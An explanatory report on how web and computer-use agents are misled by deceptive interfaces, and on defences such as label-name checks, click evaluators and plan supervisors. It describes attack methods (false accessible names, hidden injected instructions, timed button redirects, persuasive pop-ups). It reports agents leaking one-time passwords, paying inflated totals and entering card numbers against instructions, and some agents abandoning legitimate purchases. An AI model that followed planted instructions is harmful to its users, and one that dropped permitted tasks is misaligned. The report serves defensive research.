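# Defences against deceptive interfaces for computer-use agents

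## How does a computer-use agent see a page, and how can the page mislead it?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a browser or desktop by viewing the screen, clicking or typing, and then checking the result. A web agent works only inside a browser. People use these agents to search, fill in forms, shop online and manage accounts. The user is often already logged in, so a wrong click can spend the user's money or give away their password.

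An interface deceives an agent when its appearance, code or timing leads the agent to do something the user did not ask for. Researchers and browser makers have built several defences. Some compare the words on a button with its name in the page's code, or check which control a click would hit. Others hold a risky action until the user approves it, or keep the page's text away from the part of the agent that makes decisions. The deceptions each defence can catch depend on what the agent receives from the page and how the agent acts on the page.

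### The agent loop

*Computer use tool*, Anthropic's developer guide for running its Claude models on a desktop, calls the basic cycle the "agent loop". The model requests an action, such as a screenshot or a click. A program on the developer's side carries out the request and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting an action. Because the model acts on the browser only through this program, developers can use the program as a defence by having it inspect, delay or refuse any click before it happens.

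The model can also use a single observation to request several actions at once, such as clicking a field, typing and pressing Enter. Because a single batch of actions can complete a purchase, Anthropic advises developers who want human confirmation to ask for it before each action in the batch.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer-use agent's interaction with a page as a loop. At step *t*, the page is in state *s*ₜ and the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ = *O*(*s*ₜ). The agent selects an action *a*ₜ based on that observation and the user's goal. The browser applies the action, and the page moves to a new state. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, models the same loop as a partially observable decision process, which means that the agent receives only the observation, never the state itself. A page can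 mislead the agent if the observation omits or misrepresents part of the state, or if the state changes before the browser applies the action.

### What the agent receives and how it acts

Agents receive a page as a screenshot, as text describing its structure, or as both. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks across several operating systems, supports all three and uses screenshots for its main tests.

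The structural text comes from the browser. According to MDN's reference page *Accessibility tree*, the browser first converts the page's markup into the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of objects for every element, attribute and piece of text. It then uses the DOM to build a simpler tree for screen readers and similar software. This accessibility tree holds each control's role (button, link, text box), its state and its accessible name, the text that identifies the control to a screen reader. The accessible name usually matches the words on the control, but it doesn't have to.

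Developers have a practical reason to prefer the accessibility tree, which can be much shorter than the page's HTML. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), Vardanyan, the founder of a browser-agent company, describes a form with one text field, for a weight in kilograms, that took more than 100 lines of HTML but two entries in the tree. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) also rules out full HTML because it quickly uses up the amount of text a model can take in.

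Both views have limits. A screenshot usually doesn't show where a button leads, and Vardanyan found that models working from images often missed small, crowded targets such as the days in a calendar. The tree contains little of what appears in applications like Google Sheets and Figma, which draw their contents on a canvas, and it may not show which of two overlapping elements is on top. Developers also leave descriptions out of the tree. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) found no description on about 43% of the elements that needed one in its newer collection of app screens, though the study treats that figure as an upper bound.

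An agent can act on a page by clicking at a pair of coordinates or by selecting an element by name or reference. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* accepts either. It recommends references where the page has a usable tree, because they still work when the layout shifts. It recommends coordinates for canvases and other content that the tree does not describe. OpenAI now recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts to operate the interface, but those scripts mostly act in the same two ways.

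### One button in three forms

Take a shop's checkout page with a button that places the order. In the screenshot the button is a patch of pixels: a blue rectangle with the white words "Place order", centred 912 pixels from the left edge and 640 from the top. In the HTML it is an element inside a form:

```html
<form action="/orders" method="post">
  <button id="place-order">Place order</button>
</form>
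```

In the accessibility tree, in the format of Anthropic's browser tool, it shrinks to one line:

```
button "Place order" [ref_7]
```

An agent can press it with either of two commands, written here in shorthand:

```
left_click (912, 640)
left_click ref_7
```

Of the three representations of the page, only the screenshot shows the button's colour and its prominence beside its neighbours, and only the HTML contains the address, /orders, to which the browser will send the form. On an honest page, a coordinate click and a reference click press the same button. The coordinate click hits whatever is at that point when the click arrives, while the reference click goes to the element that the developer's program stored under ref_7. If that element is gone, Anthropic tells developers to return an error so that the model reads the page again.

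### Conflicting channels, visible persuasion and change over time

Suppose someone adds one attribute that changes the button's accessible name to "See delivery options" while its visible label still reads "Place order". An agent that reads only the accessibility tree and is looking for the delivery cost will click the button and buy the goods. This is deception by conflicting channels, in which the page's pixels and structure do not match. The mismatch can also be in position, as when a transparent element covers the button and receives the click.

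The deception can also be in a button's destination. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built pop-ups with an ordinary "Sign in" or "Continue" button whose address, present only in the HTML, led to an attacker's page or started a download. They tested agents that received only screenshots and agents that also received a list of the page's controls. The list gave each control's number, role and label but not its address, so neither kind of agent could know where the button led.

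In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) study a related gap, between what the agent sees and what the person sees, which they call "human-agent UI desynchronization". In phone apps, they placed content in the strip of screen behind the front camera, where it appears in screenshots but the user cannot see it. They also wrote text in a colour barely different from its background, and none of the 195 people in their user study spontaneously noticed it. Because that text is in the pixels, a program that compares pixels with the page's structure might find that they match and pass the page.

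Visible persuasion can mislead an agent even when a control's words, accessible name and position are all consistent, because it acts on the agent's judgement. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. For example, a checkout page might show "Place order with insurance" as a large bright button and the plain order as a faint link underneath. Visible persuasion also includes advertisements drawn to look like the shop's own buttons and pop-ups with false notices that the session has expired. Attackers can combine persuasion with other methods, as in the pop-ups of Zhang and colleagues, which display persuasive content and also hide where they lead.

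Change over time exploits the interval between the agent's observation and its action. This is the check-to-use gap, which security researchers know as time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. A model may need several seconds to choose its next step, and the page stays live all the while. Jiang and colleagues give an exact condition. Let *s*_c be the state of the page when the agent observes it, *s*_u the state when the action arrives, and Bind(*a*, *s*) the element or value to which action *a* refers in state *s*. The agent is vulnerable when

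*s*_c ≠ *s*_u and Bind(*a*, *s*_c) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*_u).

A change to the page before the agent clicks is harmful only if it alters what the click will do. A ticking clock in the corner of a checkout page is harmless because the point (912, 640) is still on the "Place order" button. If a banner slides over that point, the same click lands on the banner. This can happen without an attacker. On the Forbes homepage, Jiang and colleagues recorded an advertisement that loaded late and covered part of the area a reader would click. A value can also change while the button stays in place, such as when the total beside it rises from $40 to $90 after the agent has compared it with the user's limit.

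### Where prompt injection fits

Prompt injection is text placed in content that an agent reads and mistaken by the agent for an instruction. It is possible because language models process instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, as Google (2026) explains in its guidance for developers of web tools. A single attack can be both prompt injection and one of the three kinds of deception, because prompt injection describes the text's effect on the model, while the kinds of deception describe what the attacker does to the interface.

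A page can mislead an agent with hidden commands, a familiar form of prompt injection. Vardanyan recounts how the security team at Brave, a browser maker, hid instructions in white text on a white background and in HTML comments. When the user asked Perplexity's Comet browser only to summarise the page, it followed those instructions and even fetched one-time passwords from the user's email. A prompt injection can also be in plain view, such as an instruction in a product review for any AI reader to buy another brand.

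But the button with the false accessible name contains no instruction, and neither does the late banner. Jiang and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their study. Zhang and colleagues use the term more loosely, calling their pop-ups "visual prompt injection" although the text is only a routine request to sign in or prove that one is human. Whatever the attacks are called, a filter built to find suspicious commands has very little to detect in any of these cases.

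### Who might be hostile

The owner of a site has the most control over the page. *SecureWebArena* (2025), a security benchmark for web agents, lets a malicious owner change the DOM, the styling and the content, but not the address bar, the browser's settings or the agent's instructions. A dishonest shop can therefore make the page's appearance match its DOM or differ from it. The developer of a hostile phone app, the attacker Li and colleagues assume, has much the same control over the app.

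On an honest site, the danger may come from text that users post. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, lists user reviews among the places where the Chrome security team expects injected instructions. Unless the site has some other flaw, a reviewer controls only the text of the review and cannot rename the "Place order" button or cover it.

How much an advertiser can do on someone else's page depends on the ad's format. A static banner is just an image, but an HTML5 banner includes code. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) warns that an advertiser who controls that code can rewrite the DOM to get past checks that look for frames marked as advertisements.

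The last possible attacker is software on the user's machine. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes a compromised browser extension that waits for the agent to begin a payment, then redirects the "Place Order" button to the attacker's server one second after the screenshot. This can work even when the shop is honest and its address is correct.

Every defence assumes at least one of these attackers, sometimes implicitly. Hiding advertisement frames from the agent helps against advertisers but not against a dishonest shop. A check that relies on the DOM to establish what is on the page can expose an image that imitates a button, but it is unreliable against a dishonest site owner, who writes the DOM.

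### How to measure a defence

Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the deception makes the agent do what the attacker wants. Researchers define success differently. Zhang and colleagues separate three levels: diversion, when the agent lands on the attacker's page; engagement, when it interacts with that page; and compromise, when it completes the attacker's aim, for example by typing into a false sign-in form. An earlier study of pop-ups counted the first click as success. The same agent can score very differently under these two definitions, so rates from different papers are seldom directly comparable. The rate also depends on the attacker's effort. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and can revise the pop-up over up to ten rounds of feedback, while a fixed attack is tried only once.

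A false alarm occurs when a defence blocks or flags a legitimate page or action. This can often happen because many controls on legitimate pages have no description and many page layouts shift as advertisements load. Task completion is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent finishes, and the relevant measure for a defence is how much it reduces that share.

None of these numbers means much alone. A program that blocks every click has an attack success rate of zero, but it can't complete a purchase. Weak agents can also have low rates, because an agent that can barely operate a site is hard to lead astray there. In the calendar-site tests in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, attacks on an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only 9 of 104 trials, but the agent completed only 13 of 104 tasks when nobody was attacking it.

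Small false-alarm rates also add up over a long task. If a defence flags 2% of legitimate actions, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 actions is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Nearly half of all legitimate tasks of that length would therefore fail if an alarm ends the run, as it does in the tests of Zhang and colleagues, or be interrupted needlessly if an alarm calls the user instead.

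## How often are agents fooled, and do warnings or training help?

Agents can encounter dark patterns on legitimate websites. In 2024, consumer regulators from the United States and other countries found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a reason for its own tests. The patterns were designed for human customers, but several research groups have now measured how they affect agents.

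### Agents and people on the same pages

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tests agents on 700 web tasks, each with a dark pattern on the way to the goal. A language model generated the sites for 600 tasks, and the other 100 use saved copies of real sites. In one example, the user wants a bouquet of flowers and the site adds a vase to the order. Agents can always finish the task without falling for the pattern. An attempt counts as a success for the pattern if the agent ends up with the outcome the pattern's designer wanted, even if the agent also bought the right flowers.

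The researchers sorted the patterns into six categories. The table gives the share of runs in which each category worked on the generated sites, as a range across six agents and an average for people.

| Category | What the page does | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Adds items or costs without asking | 50–86% | 55% |
| Urgency | Shows countdowns and low-stock notices | 50–88% | 23% |
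| Misdirection | Uses colour, size or wording to hide the alternative | 47–66% | 23% |
| Social proof | Displays testimonials or "people are viewing this" | 60–94% | 18% |
| Obstruction | Makes the unwanted choice hard to carry out | 86–100% | 44% |
| Forced action | Presents an extra step as if it were compulsory | 46–72% | 34% |

Four of the agents were models running in a simple program that the researchers supplied. On the generated sites, they fell for between 70.8% (GPT-5) and 78.5% (GPT-4o) of the patterns. Two agents with more developed software did somewhat better. Claude Sonnet 4 in Magnitude fell for 68.3%, and OpenAI's o3 in Browser-Use fell for 59.6%. On the real sites, the six agents ranged from 55.0% to 71.4%. The 200 people who tried the tasks, without any warning about dark patterns, fell for 31.0% on the generated sites and 33.4% on the real ones. The paper's headline figure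 of "over 70%" therefore fits the simple agents on generated sites better than the whole benchmark. Every agent still did much worse than people overall, and the best agent matched them only in the sneaking category.

On copies of the generated sites without the dark pattern, the agents completed at least 98.7% of tasks and never produced the unwanted outcome, so the patterns caused the failures. The researchers used one round of feedback from a test agent to strengthen the generated patterns, which might have made them unusually hard to avoid. The simple agents also fell for 67–71% of the patterns on real sites, which suggests that strengthening them didn't inflate the figures by much.

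### Does a more capable model resist better?

Cuvin and colleagues report the opposite. The patterns' success rate rose from 38.5% with the smallest version of the open model Qwen-2.5-VL (3 billion parameters) to 73.7% with the largest (72 billion). It rose from 37.6% to 71.2% when they let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for up to 16,384 tokens instead of 256, but more reasoning made no difference for o3.

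Some of this rise probably reflects competence, because a model that can't operate a checkout can't make the purchase the designer wants. The smallest Qwen model finished only 11.7% of the tasks, so about half of its runs or more achieved neither the user's goal nor the designer's. But one of the paper's examples shows how extra reasoning can do harm. Asked to buy the best air fryer, Gemini with a short reasoning budget dismissed a "SECURE IT NOW!" pop-up as marketing and chose a different one. With a long budget it also closed the pop-up, but later took the advertisement as a hint that the product was worthwhile and bought it.

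Ersoy and colleagues found a lower average rate. They built TrickyArena, a testbed of four websites (a shop, a streaming service, a news site and a health portal) with 14 dark patterns that can be switched on and off. With one pattern active, six agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro fell for it 41% of the time on average. Again, the agents that were best at the tasks were the most susceptible. Most agents also did worse when they could view the page as well as read its code. Some patterns that failed on their own worked in combination with others, which matters because the regulators' 2024 review found several possible patterns together on 67% of sites and apps.

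### Telling the agent to be careful

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the agent's instructions. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, tested this on 2024 models. Their pop-ups summarised the user's request in a few words and added "Please click" with the coordinates, which makes them closer to prompt injection than to an ordinary dark pattern. Agents clicked them in 86% of the steps where they appeared.

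A line in capitals telling the agent to ignore pop-ups had almost no effect on how often agents clicked them. For GPT-4 Turbo working from screenshots, the click rate rose slightly, from 93.3% to 95.9%. A longer warning that also told agents to ignore instructions to click cut the rate by about a quarter on average across three set-ups, mostly because the screenshot agent's rate fell to 52.0%. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the warning at every step, that agent clicked in only 5.9% of steps, but because a task has many steps, it still clicked at least once in 32% of tasks. It completed 8% of tasks, against 18% with no pop-ups. When the attackers dropped the words "Please click", the share of tasks with a click rose to 44%.

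Explaining the problem in more detail helps somewhat. Cuvin and colleagues put definitions and examples of dark patterns in the agent's instructions and told it to avoid them, which reduced the patterns' success by 12% on average. They then added a guardrail, a second model that checks each page, identifies any dark patterns and flags the elements to avoid, which reduced the patterns' success by 28.6%. The paper doesn't make clear whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the original rate, but either way the patterns still worked in roughly half the tasks, even with the guardrail. The agents' task success rate improved more, from 23.4% with no defence to 42.6% with the prompt and 58.3% with the guardrail.

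Both defences helped most against urgency and social proof, where the trick is visible and the agent only has to disregard it. They helped much less against misdirection, where the guardrail did worse than the prompt. One agent had to answer whether it would "oppose not allowing" the sharing of personal data. It recognised the double negative as deceptive, so a warning would not have helped. It also correctly worked out that opposing "not allowing" means allowing, but still chose "yes", which shared the data.

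Prompts work better when they give more detail about the particular trick. In Ersoy and colleagues' tests, the most effective prompts gave step-by-step instructions for avoiding one pattern, but even those reduced susceptibility by only about 32% on average. Writing such instructions also requires knowing in advance which pattern the agent will meet.

### Rules for the checkout

*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) compared a mild warning with detailed rules by running five models on 45 shopping tasks in a simulated shop. Its tool, WebDecept, adds one of seven deceptions to a page while the agent is working. The mild warning was only that websites might not be trustworthy. The detailed rules were to distrust pop-ups and banners, to avoid links that leave the site, and, before paying, to check that the cart held only what the user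 had asked for and that the total added up. Every run included a warning, so the comparison measures what detailed rules add to a mild warning.

With the mild warning, all five models failed every time in three of the seven tests. They followed links that the tool had redirected, paid for a donation that the shop had slipped into the cart, and paid a total 20% above the correct one. These rates cover only the runs that reached the deception. The rules cut the failure rate on the donation to between 11% and 27%, but the models still paid the inflated total in 75% to 100% of runs. GPT-5.1 paid it every time, although the rules told it to check the sum, and began to object only when the researchers raised the total to one and a half or two times the right price. On redirected links, GPT-4o's failure rate fell to 84%, while the other four models still failed every time.

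The models differed more on pop-ups. GPT-5.1 never clicked the standard pop-up under either prompt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet clicked it in 62% of runs with the mild warning and 41% with the rules, and those rates rose to 100% and 89% when another model wrote the pop-up to match the user's goal. GPT-5.1 did much better here than the 2024 models, but it did not do as well on the arithmetic at the checkout.

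Rules can also keep agents from completing tasks. With them, GPT-5.1's failures on the added donation fell from 100% to 11%, but its completed purchases fell from 53% to 9%. It sometimes removed the donation and carried on, as a user would want, but more often it finished without buying anything. The loss may not be as bad as it looks, because the rules told it to stop when something looked wrong, and a product could use such a stop to ask the user. Shi and colleagues also saw GPT-4o abandon tasks over pop-ups that it could have closed.

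Giving the agent more information about the page made little difference. GPT-5.1 paid the inflated total whether it had a screenshot alone, a screenshot with numbered controls, or a screenshot with the accessibility tree. The correct figures were on the page in all three cases, but the agent failed to use them.

### The part played by the software around the model

The program that carries out a model's clicks, often called its harness, also passes on the user's request and controls how much of the page the model receives. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six harness configurations with seven models. They also tested two commercial products, Claude Computer Use and Gemini Computer Use.

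The researchers pair each attack page with a clean page that requires the same action. If an agent avoids the harmful action on the attack page but can't perform the action on the clean page either, they leave that run out of the attack success rate. This keeps agents from appearing safe just because they lack the skill to perform the action.

They also score prompt injection separately from deceptive design, which covers pop-ups, advertisements, pre-selected options and extra form fields. Each model's result is an average across the open-source harnesses.

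| System | Prompt injection succeeds | Deceptive design succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use (Haiku 4.5) | 16.7% | 22.1% |
| Gemini Computer Use (3.7 Flash) | 14.3% | 25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 27.8% | 42.3% |

How well an agent resists deceptive design is a poor guide to how well it resists prompt injection, and vice versa. Of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.5 was fooled least often by deceptive design, but it fell for prompt injection more often than Qwen3-VL-30B. Both commercial products resisted prompt injection better than deceptive design. A vendor's prompt-injection score therefore can't replace a test of deceptive design. The newest OpenAI model in the study is GPT-5.2, so the results may not hold for newer models.

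The harness mattered about as much as the model. GPT-4o resisted 83.8% of all attacks, which also included harmful requests from users, in the Agent-E harness and 42.9% in Skyvern 2.0. Agent-E's higher resistance came with lower ability, as it could perform the required action in 61.3% of cases, compared with 85.3% for Skyvern 2.0.

Wu and colleagues then altered individual parts of the harnesses, using GPT-4o and 100 sampled web attacks. Agent-E divides the work between several roles, and its planner received a summary from another role without the user's original request. An instruction from the page could get into the summary and look like part of the task. When the researchers gave the planner the user's request as well, the share of remaining attacks that it stopped rose from 19.4% to 43.6%. When they removed a reminder to stick to the user's goal from Skyvern 1.0, the share fell from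 70.7% to 54.1%. Keeping the user's goal in view is an easy improvement and, unlike a rule about pop-ups, doesn't require knowing the trick in advance.

Almost nothing stopped an attack after the planning stage. Harnesses that used fixed rules to turn plans into clicks caught none of the web attacks at that point, and those that used a language model caught fewer than 5%. A click on a button or an entry in a form field looks harmless by itself. Classifiers that inspect the target of each click are one attempt to catch attacks at this stage.

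Agents sometimes took harmful actions even when the page didn't try to persuade them. The researchers included pages with a harmful option but no deceptive or commanding text, such as a course-selection form with a field for a credit card number. Among the deceptive-design pages, the text version of Browser Use took the harmful action on 41.3% of those without such text and 36.3% of those with persuasive text. In the logs, phrases typical of scams sometimes made the model more cautious, while it treated the bare field as an ordinary part of the form.

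*When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, suggests that the wording of a lure also matters. Five agents were asked to register for a course on a form that ended with a harmful extra step. With no added text, they completed that step in 55.0% of runs. The rate rose to 78.4% when a line of text presented the step as part of registering for the same course, and fell to 48.4% when the line mentioned a different course.

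An agent can also stop following a warning partway through a task. In one run in *Harness Matters*, Skyvern 1.0 was filling in a job application that asked for a credit card number at the end. Throughout the run, its prompt included an instruction not to give out sensitive information, and at first it refused to enter the number. But it didn't notice that the form had gone through, so it kept retrying. Over these attempts it called the field unsafe, then irrelevant, then necessary, and finally entered the number.

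### DUDE: training a second model to veto clicks

Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, leave the agent as it is and train another model to judge its clicks. Their system is called DUDE, for Deceptive UI Detector & Evaluator, and it works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a click at a point on the screenshot.
2. The evaluator receives the screenshot, the user's task and the coordinates. It labels the click legitimate (1), ineffective (0) or deceptive (−1), and gives a confidence γ between 0 and 1.
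3. A legitimate click goes ahead. After either of the other labels, the agent has to drop the click and look for another.

The training data is RUC (Real UI Clickboxes), a set of 1,407 screenshots with tasks. Of these, 497 show deceptive pages, 200 from real websites and 297 from an automated generator. Annotators drew a box around the correct control on every screenshot and a second box around the trap on the deceptive ones. The centres of these boxes are used as examples of legitimate and deceptive clicks, and random points elsewhere as examples of ineffective clicks.

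Training uses reinforcement learning, in which the evaluator earns a reward or penalty *R* for each judgement:

*R* = γ if the label is right, and *R* = −α · ω · γ if it is wrong.

The weight ω sets the penalty for each kind of error. It is 1 for rejecting a legitimate click and 10 for approving a deceptive one. For mistakes about ineffective clicks, it is between 1 and 2, depending on the size of the region. The factor α is meant to reduce the penalty for clicks near the edge of a region, but the printed formula makes it larger there.

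If α is 1 and the confidence γ is 0.6, a correct label scores 0.6, rejecting a legitimate click scores −0.6, and approving a deceptive one scores −6. Suppose the evaluator is sure that a click is either legitimate or deceptive, and the chance that it is deceptive is *p*. Approving it then scores γ(1 − 11*p*) on average, and rejecting it as deceptive scores γ(2*p* − 1). Approving scores higher only when *p* is below 2/13, or about 15%, so the tenfold penalty trains the evaluator to reject clicks that are probably legitimate.

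In a test of the reward's components, adding the severity weights cut the share of deceptive clicks that the evaluator approved from 27.5% to 9.75% and slightly raised its overall pass rate.

The second stage turns the remaining errors into written advice. Another model receives a batch of the evaluator's failures and some of its successes, and rewrites a short page of guidance. The evaluator then retries the batch with the new guidance. Cases it still gets wrong go back into the pool with a higher count, so they come up more often. The guidance tells the evaluator, for example, to distrust pre-checked boxes and to think before clicking the most prominent button. It adds only 200 to 400 tokens to each judgement.

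### Do DUDE's results hold up?

The researchers tested three agents on 200 tasks, alone and with two evaluators, a small one built on Qwen3-VL-2B and a larger one on UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

| Agent | Clicked a trap: alone | Small evaluator | Larger evaluator | Finished the task: alone | Small evaluator | Larger evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 43.5% | 35.5% | 58.0% |
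| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.0% | 0% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 33.5% | 63.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 4.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 36.5% | 60.5% |

UI-TARS provides the only real test of resistance to deception. With the larger evaluator, the agent almost stopped clicking traps and completed more tasks. With the small evaluator, it clicked no traps, but its task success dropped by eight points, which is the excessive caution the design is supposed to avoid. The claim that DUDE maintains task performance therefore depends on having a good enough evaluator.

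The other two agents initially rarely clicked traps because they rarely clicked anything useful. GLM-4.6V-Flash hit neither the right control nor the trap in about 86.5% of its runs. Its success rate rose to 60.5%, mostly because a second model rejected bad clicks until the agent found a good one. Zhang and colleagues also describe this as a real benefit, but it is evidence of more accurate clicking more than of resistance to deception.

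Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. The paper limits each agent to three steps per task, yet the agents on their own average between 16 and 29. The researchers count a run that ends in a deceptive click as ten steps, which could explain part of the gap but not averages above ten. It also can't explain the average of 5.86 steps for Qwen3-VL-4B with the small evaluator, because none of those runs ended in a deceptive click. The reported time saving for UI-TARS, from 218 seconds per task to 48, depends on the same drop in steps.

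It is also unclear which pages were in the test set. The paper describes the 200 tasks as held out from training, but the held-out part of RUC has only 74 deceptive pages. If all 200 tasks were held out, most of the test pages had no trap, and UI-TARS's 47 trap clicks mean it was fooled on at least 64% of the pages that did. That would put it close to the agents in DECEPTICON. If some tasks were not held out, the evaluator may have seen their pages in training. It is also unclear where the abstract's 53.8% reduction comes from, since the table gives an average reduction across the three agents of 92% for the small evaluator and 88% for the larger one.

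The written guidance helped less on its own. When a closed-source model received it without any further training, deceptive clicks fell from 25.0% to 19.4%. That reduction of a little over a fifth is close to what the longer pop-up warning achieved with 2024 models. All of these tests used still screenshots, so they don't show how well DUDE works on pages that change. An evaluator that works from the screenshot also can't detect a false destination in the code.

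### Repairing the page or checking the plan

Another approach is to remove dark patterns before anyone sees them. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAgent, which sits between a website and its visitor. It explores the site along the routes a user would take, looks for designs that trick people into giving up personal data, and rewrites the interface while trying to keep it working. A separate component filters out pages that carry signals aimed at misleading AI systems. DPAgent repaired 89.7% of the deceptive patterns it had correctly identified. Its detector had an F1 score of 0.82 (F1 combines missed patterns and false alarms, with a maximum of 1), so some patterns will stay on the page and some honest designs may be changed unnecessarily. The system covers privacy and is mainly meant to protect human users, though an agent could read the repaired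 page too.

The mitigation in *When Bots Take the Bait* checks what the agent plans to do on a page, without changing the page itself. Wu and colleagues first tested five agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o, on 500 pages with social-engineering lures that they call AgentBait. A lure might use a forged official notice or a promised reward to obtain personal data or get the agent to download a file. The attacks succeeded in 67.5% of trials, with little difference between frameworks.

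Their defence, Supervisor, runs two checks before an action goes through. The first compares the page with facts the agent already has, so a form addressed to hrs@company.com fails the check if the user's contact is hr@company.com. The second blocks any operation outside a list of permitted ones, which Supervisor draws up from the user's request and which distinguishes browsing, riskier clicks and data entry. The researchers report that Supervisor reduced attack success by up to 78.1% on average and increased running time by 7.7%.

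The reduction is large, but the test suits the defence because Supervisor checks for the same two conflicts that the researchers use to define AgentBait. These are a conflict between the page and the known facts, or between the harmful action and the user's goal. The inflated total in WebDecept is a harder case because the user did ask for the purchase, payment is a permitted operation, and there may be no known fact for the total to contradict unless the user gave a price.

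## What does comparing visible text with the accessible name reveal?

Most of the defences so far depend on a model judging a page correctly. A simpler check compares the words drawn on a control with its accessible name. The program that carries out the agent's actions runs this check before each click, and holds the click if the two disagree. This should catch the checkout button that reads "Place order" but has the accessible name "See delivery options".

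### How a browser names a control

Browsers follow a standard procedure, and its latest draft is W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026). W3C, the World Wide Web Consortium, publishes the web's technical standards. For an ordinary button or link, the browser works down this list and stops at the first source that gives it any text:

1. `aria-labelledby`, an attribute that points to other elements, whose text becomes the name.
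2. `aria-label`, an attribute that contains the name itself.
3. HTML's own labels, such as the `alt` text of an image or the `<label>` of a form field.
4. The control's contents, including any text that the stylesheet adds before or after them.
5. The tooltip, which in HTML comes from the `title` attribute.

The words on a button are its contents, so they come fourth. Any `aria-label` replaces them:

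```html
<button id="place-order" aria-label="See delivery options">Place order</button>
```

The screen still shows "Place order", but the accessibility tree now contains only `button "See delivery options"`. The attribute that sets this name gives screen readers something to read out for elements without words, such as a magnifying-glass icon. But the procedure for computing the name doesn't require it to resemble the visible text.

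A name can also include words that nobody can see, even without an `aria-label`. The procedure leaves out text that the page has explicitly hidden, for example with `display:none`, but keeps text that is fully transparent, off the screen or behind another object. If `aria-labelledby` points to a hidden element, the browser includes that element's text too.

### The accessibility rule

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines already require a control's accessible name to contain its visible text label (rule 2.5.3, "Label in Name"). W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.3 Label in Name (Level A)* explains that the rule is mainly for people who control a computer by voice. Someone who reads "Place order" will say "click Place order", and the command fails if the button has another name. Users can also trigger the button by accident if they say its hidden name. The rule was not written with attackers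 in mind, and it doesn't apply to controls without a visible label.

Developers can test for it automatically. The axe-core testing library has a check, still marked experimental, which Deque University's *Elements must have their visible text as part of their accessible name* describes. It covers buttons, links, tabs and similar controls that have both visible text and an `aria-label` or `aria-labelledby`. W3C's *Proposed Visible label is part of accessible name* gives an exact algorithm for the same comparison:

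1. Delete anything in round brackets from both strings.
2. Ignore differences of case and convert characters to a standard form.
3. Replace punctuation, emoji and letters used as symbols (such as an X for "close") with spaces.
4. Split each string into words.
5. Pass the control if the label's words appear in the name, in the same order and with nothing between them.

A control passes when the words of its label appear consecutively and in the same order in its name. The label "Next Page" passes with the name "Next Page in the list". "Discover It" fails with "Discover Italy" because the algorithm compares whole words. "Download specification" fails with "Download the specification" because "the" separates the label's two words.

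### Turning the rule into a defence

A developer could build the same test into the program that carries out an agent's clicks:

1. The agent proposes a click, and the program identifies the target element. For a click at coordinates, it must first ask the browser which element is at that point.
2. The program gets the drawn text, either from the DOM or by running character recognition on that part of the screenshot.
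3. It gets the accessible name from the browser and runs the comparison above.
4. If the name contains the drawn text, the click goes ahead.
5. If not, the program takes a new screenshot and a new copy of the tree, in case one of them was out of date, and compares again.
6. If the mismatch remains, it asks the user or has the model choose again from the screenshot alone.

Reading the visible text from the DOM is fast, but the site's owner controls the DOM. A button can display its words as an image, and W3C's proposed test ignores text in images. It can also use an altered font that draws different letters from the ones in the code. Character recognition catches both, but it is slower and makes mistakes with small or stylised text.

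The table runs the comparison on four invented controls.

| Control | Drawn text | Accessible name | Result | Right result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout button with a false name | Place order | See delivery options | Mismatch | Yes |
| Bin icon that empties the cart, with a false name | None | Save for later | Pass | No |
| Honest abbreviation | Qty | Quantity | Mismatch | No |
| Honest German button with an English name | Jetzt kaufen | Buy now | Mismatch | No |

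The icon passes because it has no text, and an empty list of words is part of every list. A defence would be safer if it treated a control without text as undecided and had a model look at the picture. Other icons can fail the check wrongly. A common technique puts the word "search" in the DOM and uses a special font to draw it as a magnifying glass. If the button's accessible name is "Find", a program that reads the DOM reports a mismatch, while character recognition finds no text.

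W3C's proposed test excludes labels with abbreviations, but a program has to recognise an abbreviation before it can exclude the label. A list of common abbreviations would help. Translated labels are harder because the program needs a translation before it can compare anything, and judging whether two phrases mean the same thing again requires a model.

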